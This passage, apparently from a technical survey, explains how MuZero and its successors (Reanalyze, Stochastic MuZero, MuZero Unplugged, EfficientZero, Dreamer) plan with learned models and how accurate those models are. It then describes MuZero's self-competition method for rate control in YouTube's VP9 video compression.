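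A learned model might be accurate enough for the short searches used in training but fail in longer ones, where errors have more chance to accumulate. The researchers tested this in Go by giving the trained programs more time per move. MuZero had trained with searches of about 0.1 seconds. It kept pace with AlphaZero, which searched with the real rules, at up to 10 seconds per move, or very roughly 80,000 simulations instead of 800. According to Schrittwieser and colleagues, MuZero gained more than 1,000 Elo points between 0.1 and 50 seconds per move, similar to the difference between a strong amateur and the best professional.

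This is strong evidence that a learned model can replace the rules of Go in a search. But it measures playing strength, which is weak evidence of the model's accuracy in positions that good players avoid. Later researchers tested that accuracy directly.

### Results on Atari games

Researchers express each Atari score as a percentage on a scale where random play is 0% and a human tester is 100%. In Ms. Pac-Man, random play scored 307 points, the human 6,952 and MuZero 243,401, or 3,659%. The table compares MuZero with the best earlier programs, all model-free.

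| Program | Frames per game | Median score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | 37.5 billion | 1,921% | 4,025% |
| MuZero | 20 billion | 2,041% | 4,999% |
| Rainbow | 200 million | 231% | not given |
| LASER | 200 million | 431% | not given |
| MuZero Reanalyze | 200 million | 731% | 2,169% |

MuZero beat R2D2 in 42 of the 57 games after a tenth of the training time. The median does not show that MuZero scored below the human tester in six games, including Montezuma's Revenge, where it scored zero and the human scored 4,753. In Skiing, it did worse than random play. MuZero probably failed at Montezuma's Revenge because the player must complete a long series of correct actions before scoring anything. An agent that never finds a reward has only zeros to learn from, and its search cannot find rewards that its model has not learned to predict.

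Extra search helped MuZero much less in Atari games than in Go. MuZero trained with 50 simulations per decision. When the researchers varied this number after training, scores rose slightly up to about 100 simulations, then levelled off and declined a little in much longer searches. MuZero played well even with a single simulation, which means following its policy without planning. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that search helped less because the model was less accurate for Atari games than for Go.

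If planning adds so little during play, the model's main benefit may come in training. Two experiments on Ms. Pac-Man support this:

- Training without the search: the researchers kept the network the same size but trained it with Q-learning, and it played without any search. It reached the same final score as R2D2, but it learned more slowly than MuZero and finished far below it. They think that the search provides a better training signal than the noisy and biased targets of Q-learning.
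- Training with less search: they trained separate networks with between 5 and 50 simulations per move and then tested them all with 50. Networks trained with more simulations learned faster and scored higher. Even six simulations, too few to try all eight actions once, were enough to learn an effective policy.

The Q-learning comparison both changed the training targets and removed search from play. Most of the difference probably came from training, since MuZero played well with one simulation. Both experiments covered only one game.

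### Reanalyze: learning more from each game

MuZero Reanalyze is a variant that needs fewer real games. It returns to situations the agent has already played and searches them again with the latest network. For example, if the agent reached a maze position early in training, when its search was poor, the new search usually finds a better policy, which becomes the training target without more real play. These fresh policies were the targets in 80% of training updates.

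The variant also reused its data more, drawing each recorded state for training about twice on average, while standard MuZero drew only about one in ten. To keep the network from memorising this smaller set of games, the researchers reduced the weight of the value errors and shortened the value target from ten steps to five.

With 200 million frames per game, or about 39 days of non-stop play, Reanalyze reached a median score of 731%, against 431% for the best earlier program with the same amount of data. Standard MuZero's median was almost three times as high, but it used more than ten years of play per game. Reanalyze also needed much less computation, equivalent to about two weeks of training on a single GPU.

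### What MuZero still received

The BBC's *DeepMind's AI agent MuZero could turbocharge YouTube* quotes David Silver, who led the work with Schrittwieser, as saying that the program could "discover the rules of the world" by trial and error. That is true only in a loose sense. MuZero learned to predict the consequences of the rules for its own play, and nothing in its training required it to represent them as rules. It also had several kinds of help:

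- The real game. MuZero's moves always took effect in a program that enforced the exact rules.
- A score. The game supplied points or a final result.
- The legal moves at the root of the search. The game listed the available actions with each observation, and MuZero excluded all others from its next move. Deeper in the tree it had no such list, but the network quickly learned to avoid illegal moves because they never occurred in its training games.
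- Billions of frames for each Atari game, or the output of 1,000 TPUs for each board game.

The designers also contributed some knowledge of the games. For example, they encoded a chess move with separate inputs for the starting square, the destination and any pawn promotion.

MuZero's search could not detect the end of a game, so it could continue past checkmate. To handle this, the researchers trained the network to keep predicting the same value after a game ended.

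### Chance and hidden information

The dynamics function $g$ returns one next state for each action, so it cannot represent an action with several possible outcomes. Schrittwieser and colleagues left random environments for future work. Their experiments hardly tested this limit, because the board games involve no chance and the Atari simulator is deterministic. To add some variety, the researchers began each Atari test game either with a random number of moves in which the player did nothing or from a position that a human player had reached.

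Suppose an agent can stay at home for a guaranteed reward of 0.6, or go out and meet a dog, which is friendly half the time. Petting a friendly dog gives a reward of 1, petting a fierce one gives −1, and walking away gives 0. The agent can see which kind of dog it has met, so going out is worth 0.5 on average and staying at home is better. An experienced agent pets only friendly dogs, so whenever it went out and petted a dog in its recorded games, it earned 1. A model with a single next state for "go out" does not record which dog appeared, so it predicts a reward of 1 for going out and petting the dog, and the search may wrongly prefer to go out.

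*Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) analyses this kind of error and reports that MuZero still performed surprisingly well in random environments. One reason is that the learned policy guides the search. If most dogs are fierce, then after "go out" the policy puts most of its probability on walking away, so the search rarely considers petting.

Letting $g$ draw its next state at random does not fix the problem by itself. In *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) proved that MuZero's loss can then lead to wrong values, even if the model has the probabilities exactly right. In the dog example, the model might draw a friendly dog when the real one was fierce. Training would then pull the value of meeting a friendly dog down towards the reward for meeting a fierce one. The researchers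 recommend a corrected loss for the model and a standard method for learning the values. They also found that with a deterministic $g$, the original loss can recover correct values even in a random environment.

*Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model* introduced Stochastic MuZero, which separates the agent's action from the chance event that follows. In backgammon, it represents the position after a player's move and before the next dice roll as a separate state. It matched or exceeded the best earlier programs in backgammon and in 2048, a puzzle in which new tiles appear at random, and it played Go as well as the original MuZero.

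The *Nature* paper lists games of imperfect information among the extensions left for future work, along with environments that change over time and games that are not zero-sum. MuZero can use past observations to infer some of what the current screen does not show, such as the direction a ghost is moving, but past play does not reveal an opponent's cards.

### Which of the four difficulties it addressed

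MuZero plans with a learned model, without being given the rules. In Go, chess and shogi, this worked as well as planning with the real rules. On Atari games, MuZero set a new record, although longer searches brought little benefit.

MuZero did much less to reduce the need for costly practice. Reanalyze cut real play by a factor of 100, and Silver told the BBC that learning from few experiences would suit a robot that is expensive to run. But 39 days of continuous play, with thousands of failures, would still be hard on a physical machine.

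The experiments did not test training in an inaccurate simulator, because MuZero kept playing the real game. They also involved no unpredictable opponent, because MuZero played both sides of the board games. *Vector Quantized Models for Planning* (2021) tried a harder version of chess that treated the opponent as part of the environment, so the model had to predict the position after the opponent's reply, even though several replies were possible. A planner that could represent several outcomes clearly outperformed a version of MuZero trained on recorded games.

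## How accurate learned models are, and learning from little or recorded experience

Several research groups tested the accuracy of MuZero's model by training their own MuZero agents, mostly on smaller problems, and comparing the model's predictions with what actually happened. The predictions were good for a few steps along the agent's usual line of play, but they became less accurate with each further step and were worst for actions the agent would rarely choose.

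### Error grows with every step

He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, used three problems without any randomness: Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart; Lunar Lander, where it lands a spacecraft; and the Atari game Breakout. They took a situation that the agent had reached and a sequence of $h$ actions, and compared the rewards the game gave with the rewards the model predicted:

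$$\text{error} = \left| \sum_{k=1}^{h} \gamma^{k-1} u_{t+k} - \sum_{k=1}^{h} \gamma^{k-1} r_t^k \right|$$

Suppose the pole stays up for three steps and earns a reward of 1 each time, while the model predicts 1, 0.9 and 0.7. With a discount factor of 0.9, the error is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.81 × 0.3, or about 0.33.

When MuZero chose the actions itself, the error was close to zero for short sequences and grew steadily with length. The longest sequences had ten steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and five in Breakout, matching the unroll lengths used in training. So the model was not fully value equivalent even for the policy that had collected its data.

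Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, examined the model's errors by training MuZero together with a decoder, a network that turns a hidden state back into a picture of the game. They used Go on a 9-by-9 board, Gomoku (five stones in a row), Breakout, Ms. Pac-Man and Pong. They unrolled the model for up to 20 steps and compared the decoded pictures with the real game. The Go and Gomoku boards were clear after a few steps but had blurred stones after 20. In the Atari games, small moving objects such as balls and ghosts blurred much sooner. The decoder often missed the ball in Breakout even with no unrolling, yet the agent played well, so a poor picture may reflect a weak decoder and not only a weak model.

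Predicted hidden states can also drift from the encodings of real observations without much harm. In *Visualizing MuZero Models*, de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021) studied Cart Pole and Mountain Car, in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. They traced the same run through the model in two ways. In one, the representation function $h$ encoded every real observation. In the other, $h$ encoded only the first observation, and the dynamics function $g$ predicted all the later hidden states. The two paths ended up in different regions of the hidden space. MuZero's loss does not require them to agree.

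The researchers "blindfolded" the Mountain Car agents, letting them see the real state only once every so many steps and rely on the model in between. All the agents still solved the problem with ten steps between observations, although training had unrolled the model for only three. With longer gaps, performance declined for all but one variant, which held up for as many as 200 steps. That variant had an extra loss term that pulled the two paths together. These results are encouraging but limited, because they come from a single run of each variant on a very simple problem.

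### Unfamiliar actions are harder to judge

He and colleagues also tested every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole, 256 in all, and every sequence of four in the other two games. They ranked the sequences by how likely MuZero was to choose them and found that the model's error was larger for less likely sequences.

The cause is that MuZero trains its model on its own games, so it has many examples of what follows from the actions it often chooses and few or none of what follows from the others. This is consistent with the theoretical result of Grimm and colleagues that MuZero's loss limits the model's error only for the current policy.

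This makes the model unreliable for evaluating new strategies. He and colleagues saved each agent at several stages of training and used the model from one stage to evaluate the policy from another. Each model was most accurate for the policy from its own stage. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors when evaluating the better policies that the same agent learned later. Searching deeper in a model will not find a better strategy if the model does not predict that it is better.

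To measure how much this matters for planning, the researchers ran the search without the value and policy networks. They estimated values by random play inside the model and gave every action the same prior probability. This search worked well in Cart Pole when it used the real game rules instead of the model. With the learned model, it did much worse there and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. The test is harder than MuZero's normal conditions, because without the value network all information about the future has to come from the model.

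The value network has the same weakness, as Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) showed in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*. They gave trained agents the exact simulator, so model errors could not affect the result, and replaced the usual search with breadth-first search, which tries every action at each level before going deeper. Performance collapsed. In the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, looking at all five possible actions and taking the one with the highest value was much worse than following the policy. Breadth-first search reaches many positions that the agent would normally avoid, where the value network's estimates are unreliable, and one overestimate among the five is enough to make the search choose a worse action.

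Hamrick and colleagues also trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes in a simplified Pac-Man and tested them on new ones. Searching with the learned model helped slightly up to 125 simulations per move, but performance dropped sharply beyond that. Searching with the exact simulator helped more, but scores levelled off far below those of an agent trained on the new mazes.

### Why search still helps

MuZero plays well despite these errors partly because its policy network guides the search. He et al. compared searches with and without this guidance in Cart Pole. The guided search stayed closer to the agent's usual actions, and the model's predictions were more accurate along those paths. The policy's guidance therefore saves computation, as in AlphaZero, and also keeps MuZero's search in the region that the training data cover.

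Averaging removes some of the remaining error, as it does in AlphaZero. Suppose the true value of a move is 0.5 and the four positions examined beyond it return 0.7, 0.4, 0.55 and 0.35. Individual errors are as large as 0.2, but the average is exactly 0.5. Guei and colleagues found that in Go and Gomoku, the average over 15 positions was much more accurate than a single prediction. Averaging made no difference in Pong because the errors were all in the same direction, but they stayed small enough not to affect play. When the search continued past the end of a Gomoku game, the predicted values stayed accurate for about ten moves.

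Most of the benefit of search comes during training, as MuZero's results on Ms. Pac-Man had suggested. Hamrick and colleagues switched the full search on and off at different stages in eight tasks: three Atari-style games, including Pac-Man, plus Sokoban, 9-by-9 Go and three simulated bodies that had to balance, run or stand. They scored the results on a scale from 0% for an untrained network to 100% for full MuZero.

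| Use of the full search | Median score |
|---|---|
| None, only one step of lookahead in training | 46.7% |
| Choosing actions during training | 66.7% |
| Computing the policy's training targets | 68.5% |
| Both of these | 90.3% |
| Both, and choosing actions after training | 100% |

Search improves the training targets and leads the agent to better situations to learn from. Searching after training made a large difference only in 9-by-9 Go and in Acrobot, in which the agent swings a jointed arm upright. Looking only two steps ahead during training gave reasonable results, even in Sokoban and Go.

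Too much search can lower scores. When Hamrick and colleagues raised the number of simulations after training to 625, the median score fell 4.7 percentage points below the score at the standard setting. Guei and colleagues found that scores in Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man fell once the search reached thousands of simulations, while performance in Go and Gomoku kept improving. Longer searches go deeper into the model, where errors are larger, and have more chances to reach states the policy would rarely visit.

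The studies used small networks and mostly simple games, and He and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to programs with additional loss terms. Still, the studies agree that MuZero's model is a good guide to small improvements on what the agent already does. The agent makes a small change, plays the real game, and trains the model on the results, which extends the range of play in which the model can be trusted.

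### Chance: Stochastic MuZero

The original MuZero predicts one outcome for each action, which led to the mistake about petting a strange dog in the previous section. *Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model* describes Stochastic MuZero, which avoids the mistake by giving the search tree two kinds of branching points. At decision points, the search chooses among the agent's actions as before. At chance points, it draws an outcome at random, using probabilities the model has learned. "Go out" now leads to a friendly dog in half the simulations and a fierce one in the other half. Its average value is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, so the search correctly chooses to stay at home for a guaranteed 0.6.

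The agent has to learn the possible outcomes itself. During training, an extra network assigns the observation that actually followed an action to one of a fixed set of codes. The model learns how likely each code is after each action. In Go, it learned to put all the probability on a single code, because nothing is random. In backgammon, it learned 21 outcomes, the number of different rolls of two dice.

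Stochastic MuZero played backgammon better than the Grandmaster setting of GNU Backgammon, which searches several million positions per move, while using a far smaller search. It also played 2048 without the exact simulator that the best earlier programs had used. Its designers expect the same approach to work for hidden cards, which look like chance to a player who cannot see them. That is less certain, because neither game has hidden cards, and an opponent's cards are linked to how the opponent has been betting, whereas a die has fixed probabilities.

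### Recorded data only: MuZero Unplugged

Offline reinforcement learning is learning from a fixed set of records, which suits cases like a hospital that has years of treatment records but cannot let a program experiment on patients. *Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Hubert and colleagues, 2021) adapted MuZero to offline learning by changing one setting, the share of training targets computed by Reanalyze, which runs MuZero's search again on old games. MuZero already computed most of its targets this way. The offline version, MuZero Unplugged, computes all of them this way, without playing any new games.

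MuZero Unplugged learned to play 46 Atari games from recordings made while an earlier program, DQN, was learning to play them, with 200 million frames per game. On a scale where random play is 0% and DQN is 100%, MuZero Unplugged reached a median of 265.3%. Copying the recorded actions gave about 54%, and the best competing method gave 155.6%. MuZero Unplugged matched or beat DQN in 44 of the 46 games. It could do better than DQN because the recordings contained both good and bad decisions, and it could use search to tell them apart.

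Performance was less reliable with fewer recordings. With 1% of the data, or 2 million frames, MuZero Unplugged scored 27,221 in the game Asterix, against 592 for the best competitor. But in Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, it scored −16.2 against the competitor's 19.3. The researchers point out that if an action never appears in the recordings, the model cannot learn what reward it brings. If the model wrongly predicts that such an action would be excellent, it cannot correct the error without real play.

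*Efficient Offline Policy Optimization with a Learned Model* (2022) examined four conditions in which MuZero Unplugged is likely to go wrong: recordings that cover too few situations, random environments, models of an unsuitable size and limited computing power. It proposed dropping the tree search and using the model to look only one step ahead. This method scored 43% higher on the Atari benchmark. It also reached a score of 150% in one hour, while MuZero Unplugged needed 17.8 hours on the same hardware. These results fit the evidence on unroll depth, since errors have little chance to accumulate in a one-step prediction.

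In the same 2021 work, Schrittwieser and colleagues improved learning with real play. With 200 million frames per game, MuZero's median score was 1,006% of the human tester's, up from 731% for the original Reanalyze. With 20 million frames, the median was 127%.

### Two hours of play: EfficientZero

Twenty million frames are still about four days of continuous play. The Atari 100k benchmark allows 100,000 decisions, or about two hours of play, in each of 26 games. The human tester had the same amount of time to practise. MuZero does badly under these conditions, with a median of 22.7% of the human score.

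Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, identified three reasons and addressed each in a program called EfficientZero.

1. Too little feedback for the model. Rewards in many games are rare, and a reward is only one number. EfficientZero adds a consistency loss: after $g$ predicts the next hidden state, training compares it with the hidden state that $h$ produces from the real next frame. Every frame now gives hundreds of numbers to learn from, even when the score does not change. The extra term in *Visualizing MuZero Models* worked in much the same way.
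2. Uncertain timing. In Pong, it is easy to see that a motionless player will miss the ball, but hard to predict in which frame the point will be lost. EfficientZero predicts the total reward over the next few steps instead of a separate reward for each one, so an error of one frame in the timing matters much less.
3. Outdated games. With little data, training has to reuse games that a much weaker version of the agent played, and their rewards reflect that weaker play. EfficientZero uses fewer real rewards from older games and replaces the rest with an estimate from a new search.

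EfficientZero reached a median of 109.0% and a mean of 194.3%, the first result above human level on this benchmark. Ye and colleagues then removed one change at a time. The median fell to 34.0% without the consistency loss, to 55.2% without the change to reward prediction, and to 83.6% without the correction for old games. The consistency loss, which gives the model richer feedback, was therefore the most important improvement. When the researchers decoded predicted hidden states into pictures, the frames were recognisable only if the model had been trained with this loss.

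These averages hide large failures. EfficientZero beat the human tester in 14 of the 26 games. In Private Eye, where the player must search a town for clues before scoring much, it earned 97 points to the human's 69,571.

*EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) extended EfficientZero to continuous actions, such as the force on a robot's joint, where there are infinitely many choices. At each decision, the new version samples a limited number of actions, some from the current policy and some from a flattened copy of it that gives unlikely actions a better chance. The search then uses 32 simulations to find the best action in the sample. This directly, though only partly, addresses the problem of unfamiliar actions, because the agent tries some of them and so collects data about them.

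EfficientZero V2 also uses the model to estimate values for old data, but relies on the real rewards early in training, when the model is still inaccurate. The table shows results on Atari 100k as percentages of the human score.

| Program | Year | Learned model | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | 2019 | Yes | 22.7% | 56.2% |
| EfficientZero | 2021 | Yes | 109.0% | 194.3% |
| DreamerV3 | 2023 | Yes | 49.0% | 112.0% |
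| BBF | 2023 | No | 91.7% | 224.7% |
| EfficientZero V2 | 2024 | Yes | 128.6% | 242.8% |

BBF, a model-free program, has a higher mean score than the original EfficientZero, so a learned model is not the only good way to learn from little experience. BBF used a larger network and trained on each piece of data more often. Wang and colleagues report that the advantage of EfficientZero V2 shrinks as the amount of data grows.

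### Learning inside imagined futures: Dreamer

MuZero and its successors use their models mainly for search. The Dreamer programs, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues began in 2019, instead train a policy inside the model. The agent plays the real game for a while and trains a world model on the recordings. Starting from recorded situations, the policy then acts inside the model for a short stretch, 15 steps in DreamerV3, and the model predicts the rewards. Training makes the actions that led to high predicted rewards more likely. In the real game, the agent follows its policy without search.

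Unlike MuZero's model, Dreamer's world model also learns to reconstruct what the agent sees. This gives it much more feedback when rewards are rare, but it also leads it to model irrelevant details. When Hamrick and colleagues added reconstruction to MuZero, the model became slightly more accurate, but MuZero's behaviour did not really change.

A policy trained inside a model can learn to exploit the model's mistakes. If the model wrongly predicts that driving through a wall is possible, the policy will learn to drive at walls. Keeping imagined play short limits this risk, and returning regularly to the real game exposes the mistakes. Wang and colleagues argue that even 15 imagined steps may be too many, since errors accumulate. They report that EfficientZero V2 did better than DreamerV3 in 50 of 66 tasks with limited data. In control tasks where the agent saw only camera images, EfficientZero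 V2's mean score was 726.1 and DreamerV3's was 498.5.

DreamerV3's main strength is that it handles many different kinds of task. Researchers have also used Dreamer to train physical robots without a simulator. DreamerV3's 2025 successor, Dreamer 4, learned to find diamonds in the building game Minecraft from recordings of human play, and practised only inside its own world model. CyberWorld, a network-defence system described in a later section, builds on the Dreamer approach.

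### Can experience alone be enough?

MuZero used 20 billion frames of real play per game. EfficientZero used 400,000, which is 50,000 times fewer, but its scores were much lower. Researchers disagree about how far this progress will extend beyond games.

David Silver is betting that agents can go far by learning from their own experience, and his company Ineffable Intelligence, which became public in 2026, aims to build systems that learn mainly this way instead of from human text. The best argument for the idea is that the programs from AlphaGo to AlphaZero became stronger as they relied less on human knowledge. Human records are limited, and an agent that copies them has no direct way to discover human mistakes. More computing power can give an agent more experience of its own, and that experience gets better as the agent does. If Silver is right, progress will depend mainly on getting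 enough experience and scoring it reliably.

Richard Sutton and Khurram Javed's "big world hypothesis" holds that the world is vastly larger and more complex than any agent in it, so no agent can represent it fully, however long it trains. A simulator cannot either, because it is only a small part of the world. More computing power does not close the gap, because other people and machines in the world use it too. A model can therefore only be a rough approximation that suits the agent's present circumstances, and it has to change as they change. On this view, an agent that stops learning when it leaves the laboratory will gradually get worse.

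The two positions overlap, and Sutton and Silver have argued together that AI should learn from experience. Silver's company emphasises how much an agent can discover from enough experience, while Sutton and Javed emphasise the difficulty of learning that never ends. That difficulty favours methods that update continuously with little computation, rather than one very large training run.

The finding that MuZero's models are most accurate for the current policy supports Sutton and Javed on a small scale. In those experiments, however, only the agent changed. The rules of Go and Breakout stayed the same throughout training, so success in these games cannot show how well a learned model would keep up with a changing world.

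## MuZero in YouTube's video compression

MuZero's first commercial use was in a small part of YouTube's video compression, deciding how much detail to keep in each frame. Silver told the BBC in December 2020 that DeepMind was already trying MuZero on video compression, and the system was running on YouTube by February 2022. *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression* (Mandhane, Zhernov and colleagues, 2022) describes the method. Compression has a quality score, a size limit and a constant supply of new videos, but no opponent or winner, so the researchers first had to define what would count as a win.

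### How an encoder spends its bits

An encoder is a program that compresses a video to be sent over the internet, and the viewer's device decompresses it. VP9 is a compression format that YouTube uses widely, and libvpx is the open-source encoder that produces it. Neighbouring frames usually look alike, so libvpx predicts each frame from frames it has already encoded and stores only the difference between the prediction and the real frame.

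It also rounds the numbers that describe this difference. If it rounds to the nearest multiple of 4, 37 becomes 36. If it rounds to the nearest multiple of 20, 37 becomes 40, which is less accurate but takes fewer bits to store because fewer values are possible. The quantisation parameter (QP), a whole number from 0 to 255, sets how coarse the rounding is. A low QP gives a better picture and a larger file. The encoder's rate controller chooses a QP for each frame.

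The usual measure of quality is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels (dB):

$$\text{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10}\left(\frac{255^2}{\text{MSE}}\right)$$

MSE is the mean squared error between the pixels of the original and compressed videos. An MSE of 65 gives a PSNR of 30 dB, and an MSE of 6.5 gives 40 dB.

The user sets a target bitrate, the average number of bits per second. At 512 kilobits per second (kbps), a five-second clip can use 2,560 kilobits, or about 17 for each of its 150 frames. Dividing the bits evenly among frames would be wasteful. Mandhane and colleagues describe a video with little motion in its first half and a lot in its second, such as an interview followed by sports highlights. Bits used on the interview are no longer available for the sport, where they would improve the picture more.

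Frames also depend on each other. If the encoder stores a reference frame accurately, it can better predict the frames that refer to it, so using more bits on a reference frame can save bits on many later ones.

In the mode the researchers studied, libvpx processes each video twice. The first pass collects statistics on every frame, such as how much motion it contains and how hard it is to predict. The second pass encodes the video one frame at a time. The standard rate controller uses these statistics in formulas that engineers have refined over many years.

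### Maximising quality within a budget

The task can be modeled as a Markov decision process. The state is information from the encoder about the video and the frames encoded so far, the action is a QP, and each step moves to the next frame. The reward is zero until the last frame and then equals the PSNR of the whole clip. Since the only reward comes at the end, the researchers used no discounting (γ = 1).

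The size limit turns this into a constrained Markov decision process, in which the agent must maximise one quantity while keeping another below a threshold:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}[\text{PSNR}] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[\text{bitrate}] \le \beta,$$

where $\beta$ is the target. With 256 choices for each of 150 frames, there are about 10<sup>361</sup> possible sequences of QPs, roughly as many as there are sequences of moves in Go. Standard optimisation methods such as integer linear programming need equations for how the choices affect the result, and an encoder does not supply any.

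A common way to handle such a constraint is to turn it into a penalty. The agent then maximises

$$\text{PSNR} - \lambda\,(\text{bitrate} - \beta),$$

where the weight $\lambda$, called a Lagrange multiplier, sets the price of each extra kilobit per second. The difficulty is that the right price varies from video to video. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.01 dB per kbps, so that another 100 kbps costs 1 dB. In an interview, the extra bits might improve the picture by only 0.3 dB, so the agent would leave much of its budget unspent. In a sports clip, they might add 2 dB, so the agent would exceed the budget. A lower price would help with the interview and make the sports clip worse.

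The usual remedy is to adjust $\lambda$ during training, but Mandhane and colleagues argue that rate control would need a separate value for every combination of video and target. They tested the penalty method by training a MuZero agent with it. At equal PSNR, the agent's videos took about 3.6 times as many bits as the standard encoder's. The agent exceeded the target by more than 5% on a quarter of videos, fell more than 5% short on almost three-quarters, and came within 5% on only 0.68%. The researchers struggled to tune this agent and reported one stable version, so better tuning might have helped. But using a single $\lambda$ for very different videos would produce both errors.

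### Self-competition

The researchers' solution was to score each attempt against the agent's own earlier attempts at the same video and target. For every such pair, the program stores two running averages: the PSNR, $\bar P$, and the overshoot, $\bar O$, which is the bitrate minus the target. When the agent encodes the clip again, with PSNR $P$ and overshoot $O$, it receives

$$\text{return} = \operatorname{sgn}(P - \bar P)\cdot \mathbb{1}[\bar O \le 0 \text{ and } O \le 0] \;-\; \operatorname{sgn}\big(\max(O,0) - \max(\bar O,0)\big).$$

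The function sgn gives +1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative number and 0 for zero. The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the condition in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The first part of the formula therefore compares quality, but only if both the average and the new attempt are within budget. The second part compares how far each is over budget, counting anything within budget as zero.

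The table shows three cases with a target of 512 kbps.

| Case | Average so far | New attempt | Quality part | Budget part | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within budget before and now, better quality | 7 kbps under, 38.0 dB | 2 kbps under, 38.3 dB | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Over budget before, less so now | 20 kbps over, 38.5 dB | 8 kbps over, 38.1 dB | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Within budget before, over it now | 7 kbps under, 38.0 dB | 3 kbps over, 39.0 dB | 0 | −1 | −1 |

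The agent wins in the second case although the picture got worse, and loses in the third although the picture improved by one decibel and the overshoot was under 1% of the target. Because budget always comes before quality, the agent learns to meet the target first and then to improve the picture.

The averages start at 30 dB and zero overshoot, and the program updates them after every attempt. In the published pseudocode, the newest attempt has a weight of 0.9. If the average is 38.0 dB and the next attempt reaches 38.3, the new average is 0.1 × 38.0 + 0.9 × 38.3 = 38.27 dB. The standard therefore rises almost as fast as the agent improves, and it can fall after a poor attempt.

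The formula still contains a fixed penalty weight. Mandhane and colleagues show that it is equivalent to the penalty method with $\lambda = 1$, applied to a modified problem in which the averages are part of the state. One weight is now enough because both parts of the formula are signs. A gain in quality counts as 1 whether it is 0.1 dB or 3 dB, and a failure to keep within budget also counts as 1, whatever its size. The drawback is that the agent gets no more credit for a large improvement than for a tiny one.

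### How it differs from self-play

Self-competition resembles self-play in that the standard rises as the agent improves, but there is only one player. In Go, the opponent's moves change the position the program faces next, whereas in rate control the agent competes against a pair of stored numbers that have no effect on the video or the encoder. *Beyond Games* (2023), a review of tree search with neural networks outside games, describes self-play as generating both the situations and the rewards an agent learns from, and self-competition as generating only the rewards.

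The idea is older than MuZero's work on video. Ranked Reward, a method from 2018, also gives +1 or −1, but it compares each result with a threshold calculated from the agent's recent results on all problems. Pirnay, Göttl and colleagues (2023) point out in *Policy-Based Self-Competition for Planning Problems* that, with such a shared threshold, the agent can find the best possible solution to an unusually hard problem and still score −1.

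MuZero's rate controller avoids this problem by keeping separate averages for each video and target. It compares an encoding of a crowded stadium, for example, only with earlier encodings of the same clip at the same target. The agent must therefore encode every pair several times before its averages are a sensible standard, which Mandhane and colleagues name as the main limit of their method. The amount of encoding grows in proportion to both the number of videos and the number of targets, so the method may not suit very large training sets. The researchers suggest training a neural network to estimate the averages for new videos.

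Pirnay and colleagues object that the agent also learns little about how to improve from a single number. In their method, a past version of the agent attempts the same problem, and the current agent compares its progress with that version's at each step. They tested the method on finding the shortest route through a set of cities and on scheduling jobs on machines. It did better than every single-player version they tried, including one with self-competition, while using half as many simulations per decision. The past version has to work through the problem again each time, which would take a lot of computation if every attempt meant encoding a video.

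### Training with the real encoder

The researchers called their agent MuZero-RC, for "rate controller". It has MuZero's three functions, which encode the situation, predict what follows an action, and estimate a policy and a value. Its inputs include first-pass statistics for every frame in the clip, even those it has yet to encode. It also receives the QP, size and quality of each frame encoded so far, the type of the next frame, the target, and the share of the budget it has used. The inputs exclude the running averages, so the network must estimate from the video itself what result is likely to win. This also lets the agent work on new videos, for which no averages exist.

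The training set had 20,000 clips, each three to seven seconds long, in 480p, a fairly low resolution. The target bitrates were 256, 384, 512, 640 and 768 kbps. The agent ran 200 simulations of tree search before choosing each QP, fewer than the 256 possible QP values. During training it encoded 400 million frames, or about five months of video at 30 frames per second. If every clip was paired with every target, the agent had about 27 attempts at each of the 100,000 pairs.

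The most important condition was that the real encoder, libvpx, ran in every training episode. It compressed the video using the QPs the agent had chosen, and the program measured the size and PSNR of the result. There was no sim-to-real gap of the kind that affects robots, because the same software was used in training and in deployment, and only the videos could differ.

The researchers used 3,000 processor cores for 15 hours to run the real encoder during training, while the neural networks needed only six TPUs. If the cores were busy throughout, encoding a five-second clip took about one minute of a core's time.

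A learned model was useful even though the exact encoder was available, because the encoder was too slow to use in the search. If each of the 200 simulations per frame had called libvpx to encode a frame, training would have needed roughly 200 times as much encoding. MuZero-RC instead searched with its learned model and ran the encoder only with the QP it finally chose. In Go, by contrast, DeepMind withheld the rules from MuZero's search as an experiment.

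### Extra predictions for the model

The standard MuZero loss would have given this model very little to learn from, because the agent makes about 150 decisions in a five-second clip and then receives a single +1 or −1. A model that learned only to predict this result would get no direct information about how a given QP affected a given frame.

The researchers therefore trained the network to predict four further quantities:

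- the PSNR of the last frame encoded
- the number of bits in that frame, on a logarithmic scale
- the PSNR of the whole video
- the bitrate of the whole video

These auxiliary predictions enter the loss alongside the policy and the value. As in the original MuZero, training unrolls the model for five steps, which gives six sets of predictions:

$$\text{loss} = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{k=0}^{5}\Big(l^p_k + 0.5\,l^v_k + 0.1\sum_{j=1}^{4} l^{\text{aux}}_{k,j}\Big) + 0.001\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

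Here $l^p_k$ is the policy error $k$ steps ahead, $l^v_k$ is the value error, and $l^{\text{aux}}_{k,j}$ is the error in the auxiliary prediction $j$.

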